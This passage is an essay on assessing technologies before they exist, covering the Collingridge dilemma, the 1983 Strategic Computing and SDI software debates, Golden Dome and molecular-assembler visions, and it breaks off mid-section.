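# Evaluating the risks of AI systems that exist only as roadmaps and research programs

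## What can be judged before a system exists

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeats these dates. Neither system existed when OpenAI announced the goals, so anyone assessing their possible effects on the world had to work from the plan rather than from tests.

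Judgments about systems that do not yet exist are common. Legislatures fund machines years before they work, and laboratories decide how closely to guard models they have not yet trained. Waiting for a working system would give better evidence, but by then it may be harder to change course. Technology assessment is the organized study of a technology's likely consequences, done to inform decisions about it. Much of its literature concerns how much anyone can foresee at such an early stage.

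### Plans as evidence

A roadmap is a published plan that lists future capabilities, usually with dates. It is good evidence of what an organization wants to build and the order in which it expects to build it, but poor evidence that those capabilities can be built. People write roadmaps partly to win budgets, investors and recruits, which gives them a reason to avoid cautious dates.

A funding call, which US agencies call a solicitation, describes the research a funder will pay for. It often states the budget, the length of the program, the tests that contractors must pass and the intended customer, which makes its aims harder to dismiss as talk. But funders issue calls for work that nobody can yet do, so a call doesn't show that the work is feasible. Someone other than the intended customer may also find the most use for the product.

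Design papers describe how a system would work, including its parts, what it would pursue, and where a person could step in. A critic can work out from this description how the system would fail, which isn't possible from a list of dates. But a design may have no builder, budget or users, and its flaws harm nobody while it exists only on paper.

In all these documents, aims are easier to identify than effects. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, base part of their case for early assessment on this. They argue that researchers now organize even fairly basic science around practical purposes, so assessors can debate whether a purpose is good while funders are still setting the agenda. That seems right, but a program with an admirable purpose can still have bad side effects.

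A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a date, given with a probability or in a form that someone can later mark right or wrong. A scenario is a story of one possible future, which its writer need not consider the most likely. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal, and it becomes a forecast only when someone says how likely the company is to meet it. Critics should treat forecasts and scenarios differently, because a scenario that never happens may still have helped someone notice a choice they would otherwise have missed. *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight* (Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling, 2009) describes how practice moved from forecasts toward scenarios. Technological forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s extrapolated toward a single future, while later foresight exercises assumed many possible futures that depend on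 what people do now. If the future depends on what people do, a warning can look mistaken afterwards because people heeded it.

Hazard and risk also differ. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands because chlorine can kill, but the risk depends on the valves, the maintenance and the number of people who live downwind. Before the plant is built, an assessor can see the tank in the drawings but has to guess at most of the rest. Similarly, someone reading plans for an AI system can often name a hazard with some confidence but can usually say much less about how likely it is to cause harm.

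### Technology assessment

Technology assessment began in the United States in the 1960s, partly in response to the environmental and anti-nuclear movements. A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress from 1974 to 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes its task as providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. In a 1976 statement quoted by Van Zwanenberg and colleagues, Harvey Brooks said that assessment should ideally forecast the full spectrum of possible consequences and leave the choice of policy to politics. In practice, assessors relied mostly on existing literature and expert opinion. They soon found that they could not anticipate everything, in part because a technology and the society around it change each other as they develop. The choice of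 what to assess was not neutral either, and the office brought in interested parties to answer that complaint. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported a count of nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents that the office had produced by the time a Republican Congress ended its funding.

Other organizations continued to assess technologies. In the Congressional Research Service report, Sargent counts 16 technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, between 2002 and 2019. Danish assessors involved lay people, trade unions and campaigners, and Dutch "constructive" assessment aimed to influence engineers' design decisions as well as votes in parliament. Later variants include vision assessment, which examines the futures that a program's promoters and critics describe, and real-time technology assessment, which runs alongside the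 research so that the assessment's findings can change the research. In autumn 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to bring back a technology assessment office for Congress. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, gives AI as a main reason.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, gave the standard account of why the original ambition was bound to disappoint. He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that it has or will have harmful effects and being able to change it to avoid them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are plain,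 "control has become costly and slow".

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in gasoline. Decades later the harms were well known but hard to reduce quickly, because the car had become entrenched, meaning that so much depended on it that changing it was expensive. To change the car, a country must also change its refineries, its roads and the places where people live.

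Liebert and Schmidt find that Collingridge's argument rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. He assumes that a technology passes from an early stage to a late one, though he is vague about when either begins. He also assumes that the missing knowledge is a prediction of the technology's consequences, and that control comes from outsiders, chiefly politicians. Where researchers and funders can change direction themselves, some early control may require much less than a full forecast.

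### Making mistakes cheap

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling reviewed how the dilemma is used in the literature on responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that asks scientists and funders to anticipate the effects of their work and to consult the public. They found that writers often cited the dilemma but engaged little with the rest of Collingridge's thought. Collingridge drew a different lesson from the dilemma than the one readers can easily take from it, which is that people should find out more, sooner.

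Collingridge did not expect prediction to improve. He held that people who decide about a new technology do so "under ignorance", because they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. They therefore cannot use the usual methods of weighing expected gains. They can, however, limit the damage from mistakes by making decisions that are easy to correct. Collingridge defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only minor damage that they can repair quickly and at little expense. He called this corrigibility.

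Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, so that nobody has to rely on one, and preferring technologies that tolerate error, where a wrong choice makes little difference to the final result. If nobody can tell beforehand what a remedy would cost, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money. He also advised limiting entrenchment and continuing to monitor entrenched technologies. He used electricity to illustrate a danger he called the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast seems to have been right. Meanwhile, smaller plants and energy efficiency look like the risky choice.

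Collingridge held that an assessor can judge a technology's flexibility "from the system itself", without knowing how the system will fare in the world. His indicators of inflexibility were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Plans often include these details, so a reader who cannot tell from a roadmap what harm a system will do may still be able to tell how hard it would be to back out.

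Genus and Stirling take Collingridge's argument further. They want innovators held to account for qualities that anyone can observe now, such as openness, small steps and reversibility, rather than for postulated outcomes. They also point out that Collingridge does not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence against richer and better organized interests. They add that a preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for large and fast ones.

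Croy raises the more damaging objection that correctability costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. That decision depends on how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge says nobody knows. In 1908 no one could have put a price on monitoring for air pollution. If ignorance were total, Croy argues, there would be no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other. He thinks most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue. His argument refutes the claim that more flexibility is always better, but it does less harm to the weaker claim that a rough sense of the stakes, together with a good look at how reversible a plan is, can guide a decision.

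### What early warning is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between predicting harm and correcting it later. Suppose that 10 of 100 new technologies will turn out harmful. Controlling a technology early costs 5 units, whether or not it is dangerous, while dealing with a harmful one late costs 60, including the damage done in the meantime. Waiting would then cost 600 units in total, or an average of 6 per technology, compared with 5 for controlling all of them early.

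Suppose an assessment catches 70% of the harmful technologies and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. It catches 7 harmful technologies, and controlling them early costs 35. It misses 3, which cost 180 later. It also flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones, and controlling those unnecessarily costs 90. The total is 305, or 3.05 per technology, so an assessment that is often wrong still beats both of the simple policies. If late correction costs only 15 per technology, the ranking changes.

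| Policy | Average cost if late correction costs 60 | Average cost if late correction costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Control every technology early | 5 | 5 |
| Wait and correct | 6 | 1.5 |
| Assess, then control what the assessment flags | 3.05 | 1.7 |

The value of foresight therefore depends on how hard it is to correct harms later. With these numbers, the assessment is better than waiting only when late correction costs more than about 18. Above 125, controlling everything is better than the assessment, because correcting the three harms it misses becomes too expensive. Irreversible harms belong in this upper range.

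By the same arithmetic, if correctability reduces the loss from acting late on a harmful technology from 60 to 15, the best available average loss falls from 3.05 to 1.5, so correctability is worth up to 1.55 per technology. If only 1 technology in 100 were harmful, it would be worth up to 0.45. This difference illustrates Croy's objection that the calculation needs a base rate, which is what people argue about when a technology is really new.

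### The dilemma in practice

In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (UCLA Law Review), Parson (2016) argues that the dilemma defeats regulators less often than its starkest version implies. He treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it as separate conditions and asks how strong each has been in real cases, mostly environmental ones.

New technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine or factory process still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators know roughly what to look for. They usually lag behind but tend to catch up. In other cases, strong control has made up for weak knowledge. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success because a small number of competent operators run the plants, engineers build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict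 safety rules in principle. He concedes that a few decades of experience may be too little to judge the risk of rare catastrophes, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain serious problems.

Assessing an unbuilt system is similar to assessing research that might itself be dangerous. When biologists began to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, experts disagreed about whether a catastrophe was even possible, and nobody could calculate the odds. But the researchers formed a small community, public agencies paid for much of the work, and a moratorium held while experts assessed the danger. The work then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no disaster followed. Parson acknowledges that this may have been good management or luck.

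Control has gone worse where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm after a product was in wide use, as with the chlorofluorocarbons that deplete the ozone layer. It is also difficult where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, as with people using smartphones while driving. The hardest cases, in Parson's account, include "weakly defined technologies" such as artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where a single name covers various methods and aims. A rule that applies to everything under the name is likely to restrict harmless work and miss some dangerous work, and debate about the name tends to polarize. An assessor of an AI plan probably does better to ask about a particular capability and its likely users than about AI in general.

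For the difficult cases, Parson proposes assessments in which assessors speculate openly but with discipline, and consider how people might want to use a capability. He would pair these assessments with earlier controls, on research itself if necessary, that regulators could tighten or loosen as they learn. He accepts that this would shift some power from elected bodies to technical ones, and that regulators would sometimes control more than they needed to.

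## Two US military computing programs of 1983

In 1983 the United States began two military programs that depended on software nobody yet knew how to write. In March, President Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon known as Star Wars, to work on a shield against ballistic missiles. In October, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, issued a plan for a new generation of intelligent machines, called Strategic Computing.

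The programs had separate budgets, but computer scientists debated them together because both would give software a large part in decisions that officers had made until then. Neither program had a system to examine, so critics worked from speeches, plans and advisory panel reports. DARPA later built much of what it had planned, so its targets can be compared with the results. Nobody built the missile shield, so the arguments about SDI must be judged mostly on their reasoning.

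### DARPA's plan

In *Strategic Computing* (1983), dated October 28, DARPA put the cost of the program at about $600 million over the first five years, starting at $50 million in fiscal 1984 and reaching $150 million in fiscal 1986. It chose one application for each service. The Army would get an autonomous vehicle that could cross up to 50 kilometers of open country on a reconnaissance mission, at speeds up to 60 kilometers an hour. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", which would take spoken commands, watch for faults in the aircraft and advise on tactics. For the Navy, DARPA proposed a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would guess at the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses, explain their merits to the commander and write the orders for the one the commander chose.

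All three relied on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. DARPA wanted hard applications because it expected them to "pull" the underlying technology along, and it set dated targets for speech recognition and vision. Computers were to recognize 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise by 1986, sentences drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary by 1988, and sentences with natural grammar from any speaker, drawn from 10,000 words, by 1992. The vision targets ran from "simple terrain with crude objects" in 1986 to reconnaissance in changing surroundings in 1992. Anyone could check the speech targets later, but the vision targets were looser because a phrase like "complex terrain" can be interpreted in many ways.

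Much of the plan concerned computing speed. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's navigation would take about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, while existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. One experimental robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it rolled down a corridor. DARPA put the computing needed for vision at 10 to 100 billion instructions a second in its description of the vehicle, but at a trillion in its description of the vision research. The higher number was for long-range goals, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a difference of a factor of ten or more suggests that nobody knew how hard the problem was.

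DARPA justified the program with a story from a recent war. Four aircraft approached a radar in a group and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's software followed the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and engineers at home took several days to write and deliver a correction. DARPA concluded that commanders needed computers that could adapt to surprises. Its extreme example was defense against nuclear missiles, where it expected events to move so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely, while the factors affecting each decision would be complex and very hard to predict. DARPA listed missile defense among the later uses of its battle management technology, but not as one of the program's three applications.

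### Early assessments of the plan

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group based in Palo Alto, California. Their assessment appeared in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, and *Computers and People* reprinted it that year. They objected to automated decisions in critical situations, but accepted that AI was an important technology and said they did not oppose military projects as such.

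Ornstein, Smith and Suchman began by restating DARPA's reasoning in plain English. Faster battles push commanders to rely on computers. Existing computers cannot handle surprises, so commanders have to rely on people, but people cannot keep up without computers. DARPA inferred that the country needed better computers. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman pointed out that one could instead conclude that neither people nor machines can decide reliably under such conditions.

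Their best evidence came from systems already in service. American missile warning systems had reported attacks because of a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator had mounted on the wrong drive. Each time, people had enough common sense and time to work out that no attack was under way. They argued that expert systems had less common sense than a small child, because common sense draws on a huge store of experience in ways that nobody can list beforehand. For example, someone who gives a friend directions to a house does not have to explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tire.

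They also quoted a newspaper report of a 1984 Senate hearing on space weapons, at which officials conceded that a computer might have to decide when to fire. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, replied that "we might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said he didn't want Cooper running the program.

The history of false alarms supports the claim that people needed time to intervene. The claim about common sense was more speculative, because it depended on how AI would develop. The three critics also inferred a good deal from the missile defense passage. They took it as showing that DARPA meant automatic systems to control strategic weapons, but DARPA had offered it as an example of a hard problem. Their assessment claimed that expert systems would react badly to events their designers had not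 anticipated. Although the assessment was not a forecast, the program would test this claim.

Some of the doubts came from inside the defense establishment. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA originally commissioned, two advisers who reviewed the plan for the Pentagon's Defense Science Board doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA believed and had reservations about the applications. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the Mitre Corporation, which specialized in large military systems. Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative" and recommended instead powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving.

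*Strategic computing at DARPA*, also published in the *Communications of the ACM* in 1985, was milder, describing the program as "flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound."

None of this had much chance of stopping the program. Reagan signed the law that funded it on December 8, 1983, six weeks after the date on the plan. At a conference in 1985, one participant called the program a success already, because "We've got the money." According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper had insisted on concrete applications partly because he needed to show Congress a payoff. He also played on fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project, although he had visited Japan and thought its researchers were well behind. To set dates for the vehicle project, its organizer, Clinton Kelly, asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable and then "added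 twenty percent". They objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that the researchers still thought too hard. An outsider reading the plan could not have known this.

### What Strategic Computing delivered

The program lasted about ten years and cost about a billion dollars, according to *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Its results varied widely. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* draws on Roland and Shiman and is a useful supplement to them for details of the applications.

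| DARPA's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech: 10,000 words, any speaker, by 1992 | Working systems by the end of the program |
| Language: conversation with planners and understanding of streams of text, by 1993 | Researchers beat the plan's milestones for vocabulary and error rate |
| Vision: reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 | DARPA had dropped the goal by 1987 |
| Vehicle: up to 50 km cross-country, at up to 60 km/h | In its first demonstration, in 1985, it followed about 1 km of paved road at about 3.5 km/h |
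| Pilot's associate | Ran at one sixth of the necessary speed in 1988 and never entered service |
| Naval battle management | Helped staff at Pearl Harbor by 1987 |

Speech recognition did well partly because computers got faster and partly because linguists and statisticians had given researchers good models to run on them. By 1987, roughly on DARPA's schedule, a system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognize 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy. Extra computing power helped vision much less, because machines could take in images but researchers had no methods for interpreting them with human speed and accuracy. DARPA had planned as if both problems were mainly about speed, which was true only of speech recognition.

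The pilot's associate passed its first major test in March 1988. In a simulated cockpit, Lockheed's version found a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. DARPA was not alarmed, since it expected faster machines within a few years. The Good Science Project attributes the eventual failure to other causes. The software could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where the aircraft would end up after them. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a cockpit soon. Two Air Force managers wrote in 1991 that the design had often needed technology that did not exist.

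The Navy's system at Pearl Harbor had an easier task and a much better way of finding mistakes. Its developers set up a test room near the operational headquarters and fed it the same live data, but kept it isolated so that errors could do no harm. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong. This arrangement made the project highly correctable, in Collingridge's terms. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some planning that had taken 15 hours, though officers still made the decisions.

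Brooks and Everett were the most accurate, since they doubted the AI and the applications, where the program struggled most. The complaint in the *Communications of the ACM* about overscheduling was also fair. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were right about the expert systems of the time. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of these systems, later conceded that the first generation had been narrow, brittle and isolated. But a reader who extended their pessimism to AI in general would have been wrong about speech. None of the three applications put a computer in charge of nuclear weapons, which was the danger they feared most.

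### Parnas's argument from requirements

David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, resigned from SDI's panel on computing for battle management on June 28, 1985. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He wrote that he had no general objection to weapons work and that his conclusions came from the characteristics of this project.

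He started from the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a system that continuous mathematics can describe, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. If a beam holds at 10 tons and at 20, an engineer can be confident that it will hold at 15. Programmers cannot make the same inference about a program, because a tiny difference in its input may send it down a different path, and a large program has too many possible states to test them all. They therefore work by trial and error, testing a program, releasing it, and repairing the errors that users find. Companies release a program when the discovery of new errors slows to a rate that managers can accept, without knowing that the program is correct.

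Parnas then listed six properties that any software meeting Reagan's request would necessarily have and drew a consequence from each.

1. The software must find and track targets, and tell them from decoys, without anyone knowing beforehand how either will behave. Programmers have to build assumptions about targets into the methods for recognizing objects and filtering out noise. An enemy who can change those characteristics on the day of battle can make the assumptions false.
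2. It must run on a network that the enemy is attacking, so nobody can say which computers, sensors and links will still work. Engineers had built systems that degrade gracefully, but only where failures were rare, independent and predictable from experience, where there was capacity to spare, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm.
3. Nobody can test it under realistic conditions before it is needed. Even small changes to aircraft software go through ground tests and flight tests, and errors still turn up in combat.
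4. The battle will be over too soon for people to intervene or repair anything. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He thought software became reliable only through such repairs.
5. It must meet strict deadlines, although the amount of computing depends on what the enemy does. Designers normally plan for the worst case, and here they cannot work out what the worst case is.
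6. It must join many sensors and weapons, each with its own large program and each changing independently for years. Every such connection adds to the difficulty, and the whole would be larger than anything attempted before.

From these he concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." In his introduction Parnas also claimed that such systems could not be built, which is stronger and harder to defend. The six properties support the weaker claim about confidence. A team might, by skill or luck, produce software that would work, but neither its builders nor the president would have good grounds for trusting it.

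Parnas did not need a design to make this argument. He started from the sponsor's announced purpose, worked out what any system serving it would face, and asked whether such a system could be trusted as much as the purpose required. An assessor can do the same before a program has a design, and choosing better components does not answer the objection. The method's weakness is that it depends on the stated purpose, so a sponsor can meet the objection by making that purpose less demanding.

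Four of the other essays dealt with remedies that SDI's supporters might propose. Parnas thought better software engineering would reduce errors but not remove the need for field tests. He distrusted rule-based AI because its builders added a rule whenever they met a case the old rules did not cover, and ended up with programs whose behavior they understood poorly. He thought "automatic programming", in which a person states what is wanted and a computer writes the program, had always been another name for programming in a higher-level language. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

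In the last essay, about the sponsors, he wrote that no member of the panel had built real battle management software and that all of them stood to profit if the program continued. Some people had told him that they knew the software could not be built but wanted the funding to continue because it might pay for good research.

### Two replies

John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were presenting a political objection as a computer science one. In draft notes from July 1985, *Computing for SDI*, he wrote that "there is no law of computer science" against verifying even the most complex programs, though the work might take great effort and a long time. He added that the defense did not have to be perfect to deter an attack, and that an attacker's devices for getting through it would also rely on software that was hard to debug.

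McCarthy developed the case in a letter dated July 31. An official study had estimated that missile defense would take 6 to 10 million instructions. McCarthy replied that AT&T's telephone switching program had 50 million lines and about three times as many interconnections, and that it had worked from the moment the company turned it on. He argued that programmers could prove parts of the defense software correct, have a computer check the proofs, and test the software in simulated battles harder than any real one. He and Parnas took the argument to the RISKS Forum (1985), an online digest about the hazards of computers.

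McCarthy was right that no theorem rules such programs out, and the telephone network is good evidence that size alone is not fatal. But it does not answer Parnas's other points, because callers do not secretly redesign their telephones to defeat the exchange, and engineers know a great deal about a normal day's calls. The proposal to use proofs has a similar gap. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which for missile defense has to include a model of the enemy's missiles and decoys. McCarthy himself noted that the simulated environment would have to be available as a program before anyone could verify the defense against it. If the model is wrong, missiles can get through even when the proof is flawless. Simulated battles have the same limitation, since they can be harder than a real attack in every way the programmers thought of and still leave out something the enemy does.

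The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a more careful reply in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It concluded that the necessary software was within reach of technology that could be developed in several years. But it accepted parts of Parnas's case, calling battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and agreeing that a full-scale test was impossible short of a war. It also criticized SDI's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating software as something to add later, at less than 5% of the cost.

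Because a missile shield in which every part depends on central coordination is very hard to test, the Eastport Study Group favored loosely connected groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own. It estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20% in the cases it examined, and considered such coordination a likely source of failures. Independence would also make tests more informative. The group argued that although the United States had never fired all its missiles at once, planners could assume that about 80% of missiles of a given type would work if that type had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

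This largely answers Parnas's points about coordination and size. It helps less with unknown targets, because separate satellites may run the same software and share the same mistaken assumption. In an invented example, a shield has 100 satellites, and tests suggest that each has an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, about 80 will work, and there is almost no chance that fewer than 65 will. If instead there is a 20% chance that the enemy's decoys fool their shared software, and all the satellites work otherwise, the average is still 80, but the country has a one in five chance of having no defense. Tests against the wrong decoys would not reveal which of these cases applied.

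The group also lowered the goal. It did not expect early deployments to be "near-perfect", but thought they would be useful if they left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. That aim is reasonable, though far more modest than making nuclear weapons obsolete, and Parnas's argument has much less force against it.

It is hard to say how far Parnas influenced any of this. The group thanked him in its report, and the SDI office, in a covering note of February 1986, agreed that battle management might be the program's hardest problem. But an earlier official study had already warned against leaving the software until last. Nobody ever built the system, as Jon Jacky, another critic from the time, notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. No attack tested Parnas's prediction, and the shield's absence in 2005, when his 20 years were up, is only weak evidence for it.

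### Which of Parnas's reasons have lasted

Some of Parnas's reasons concerned the tools of 1985, and many of those are now out of date. By late 2026, AI systems write long programs from requests in ordinary English, a kind of automatic programming he did not expect to become practical for systems like SDI's. They also produce computer-checked proofs on a scale far beyond his 500-line limit. His point about size is less serious now that software can check thousands of connections between programs whenever one changes. Computing power is so much cheaper that designers can allow a far larger margin for unexpected load, although an enemy can still try to exceed it.

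His point about repair has also weakened. The engineers in DARPA's radar story needed several days to correct their software. An AI system might now find the fault and write a correction within minutes, perhaps during the battle. But commanders would then be relying on a program that nobody had tested, when an error would do the most harm.

The reasons that came from the task itself have held up better. The enemy still chooses its decoys and tactics and has every reason to hide them. A realistic test would still require a realistic attack. Proofs still depend on a specification, and better proof tools don't reveal what the other side has built. Even in the essay on AI, Parnas gave a reason of this kind. He noted that AI researchers usually worked on problems that human experts could already solve, and asked whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Modern AI learns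 from examples rather than from experts' rules, but examples of an adversary's secret decoys are just as scarce. His complaint that one never knows when a rule-based program will fail also applies fairly well to neural networks, whose builders understand their inner workings even less.

A critic in 1985 could have separated these two kinds of reason by asking whether each would still apply to a much better programmer. Such a programmer could handle the size of the software and write the proofs, but would know no more than anyone else about the enemy's decoys.

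### Golden Dome

The question is current again. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space able to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In May 2025 he said it would be operational in about three years, with a success rate very close to 100%.

A promise of near-perfect protection brings back the standard that Reagan set and the Eastport Study Group gave up, and Parnas's argument is strongest against that standard. Engineers are in a better position than in 1985 because they can launch satellites cheaply and in large numbers, test a few in orbit, and replace the software on the rest. Whether such tests justify much confidence depends on how much the satellites rely on one another, and on whether the test targets carry decoys that the software's developers have never seen. In Parnas's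 account, software becomes reliable through repeated trial and repair, and a three-year schedule leaves little time for that.

The older worry about false alarms also applies. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so a shield that strikes during that time must fire almost as soon as its sensors report a launch. That leaves people less time to catch a false alarm than they had when they realized that earlier alarms came from the moonrise and the geese.

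## Molecular assemblers and the assessment of visions

The molecular assembler began as an idea in a book, whereas the missile shield that Parnas attacked already had a budget and a purpose announced by a president. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a machine, far too small to see, that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together exactly where a design specified. Given raw materials and instructions, it could make almost anything the laws of chemistry allow, including another assembler.

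Drexler's assemblers had to copy themselves because one working alone would take far too long to make anything large. He imagined a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion of them, and in less than two days, if the raw materials lasted, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler warned that, because they multiply so quickly, replicators tough enough to live outdoors might spread faster than anyone could stop them and consume the living world. This became known as the gray goo problem.

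Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. His article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves, which could multiply the harm from a mistake or an attack. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

Officials were making large promises at the same time. *Vision Assessment* (Frey, Dobroc and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1999 US government brochure, "Shaping the World Atom by Atom", which promised "unprecedented understanding and control over the fundamental building blocks of all physical things". In January 2000, President Clinton announced a national research program and spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, though he acknowledged that some goals might take 20 years or more.

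Promoters and critics could both sound certain because they shared a premise. Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, observes that people in such fields tend to assume engineers can build anything that doesn't contradict the known laws of nature. Living cells gave this premise some support because they contain molecular machines that assemble proteins, but they don't show that people can design a machine that assembles rocket engines. Nothing had been built, so there were no failed tests to count against either side. The word "nanotechnology" helped too, because it covered both assemblers and better coatings, so progress on coatings could pass for progress toward assemblers. Armin Grunwald, in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, adds that people who write such visions supply milestones and roadmaps to set their work apart from science fiction.

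### From guiding visions to a method

In the early 1990s, researchers in Berlin studied *Leitbilder*, or guiding visions, such as the paperless office. A shared vision lets engineers, managers and officials work toward the same end without agreeing on a detailed plan. In the Netherlands, John Grin and others were developing forms of technology assessment in which the interested parties examined one another's assumptions. Grin and Grunwald combined the two lines of work in a 2000 book, also called *Vision Assessment*. If visions steer research before a product exists, an assessor can study the visions at that stage.

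Nanotechnology became the main test of the idea. Grunwald developed the idea into a method at the technology assessment institute he heads in Karlsruhe. A working guide by Schneider (2023) divides the method into analysis, evaluation and "shaping", which means using the results to change the debate or the vision itself.

In the analysis, assessors collect the different versions of a vision and ask who is speaking, to whom, and what problem the technology is supposed to solve. They also look for the knowledge behind each claim. For the assembler, this analysis separates one story into several claims, some much better supported than others.

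| Claim | What it rested on around 2000 |
|---|---|
| Machines can place single atoms | Experiments, including one in which IBM researchers spelled the company's name in xenon atoms |
| One machine can build most stable structures this way | Calculations and an analogy with the machinery of cells |
| The machine can copy itself | The example of living things, which use very different chemistry |
| The copies could live outdoors and overrun other life | An analogy with bacteria and invasive species |

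The evaluation covers both feasibility and values. On feasibility, claims lower in the table have weaker support. Joy's warning depended on all four claims, while most of what Clinton promised required only better materials and instruments. Doubts about the assembler were therefore little reason to doubt the research program, and progress in the program was little reason to fear gray goo.

The questions about values in Schneider's guide are whether a vision serves sustainable development, whether its goals match those a society has chosen democratically, and whether it helps people think of alternatives. The assembler does badly on the last question. Drexler thought somebody would build the technology whatever others did, so the main choice was who built it first. Joy wanted to stop whole lines of research. Neither position offered much to someone who wanted stronger materials without replicators.

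Assessors then take the results into public or political debate. In the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), Grunwald, who runs the German parliament's technology assessment office, says that it gives members of parliament options with their likely costs and conflicts, and leaves the recommendation to them. For nanotechnology in 2000, one useful option would have been to fund the materials research, test the new particles for toxicity, and name an experimental result that would reopen the question of replicators, such as a machine that copied part of itself.

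### Visions as evidence about the present

Early studies of nanotechnology had trouble judging whether its visions were feasible. Frey and colleagues recount that many were too vague and distant to check against existing knowledge. Researchers also found that a vision's influence depended little on its realism. People could argue about the risks of self-replicating robots, and invest or campaign accordingly, without literally believing in them. Vagueness even increased a vision's influence, because each group could read its own concerns into it.

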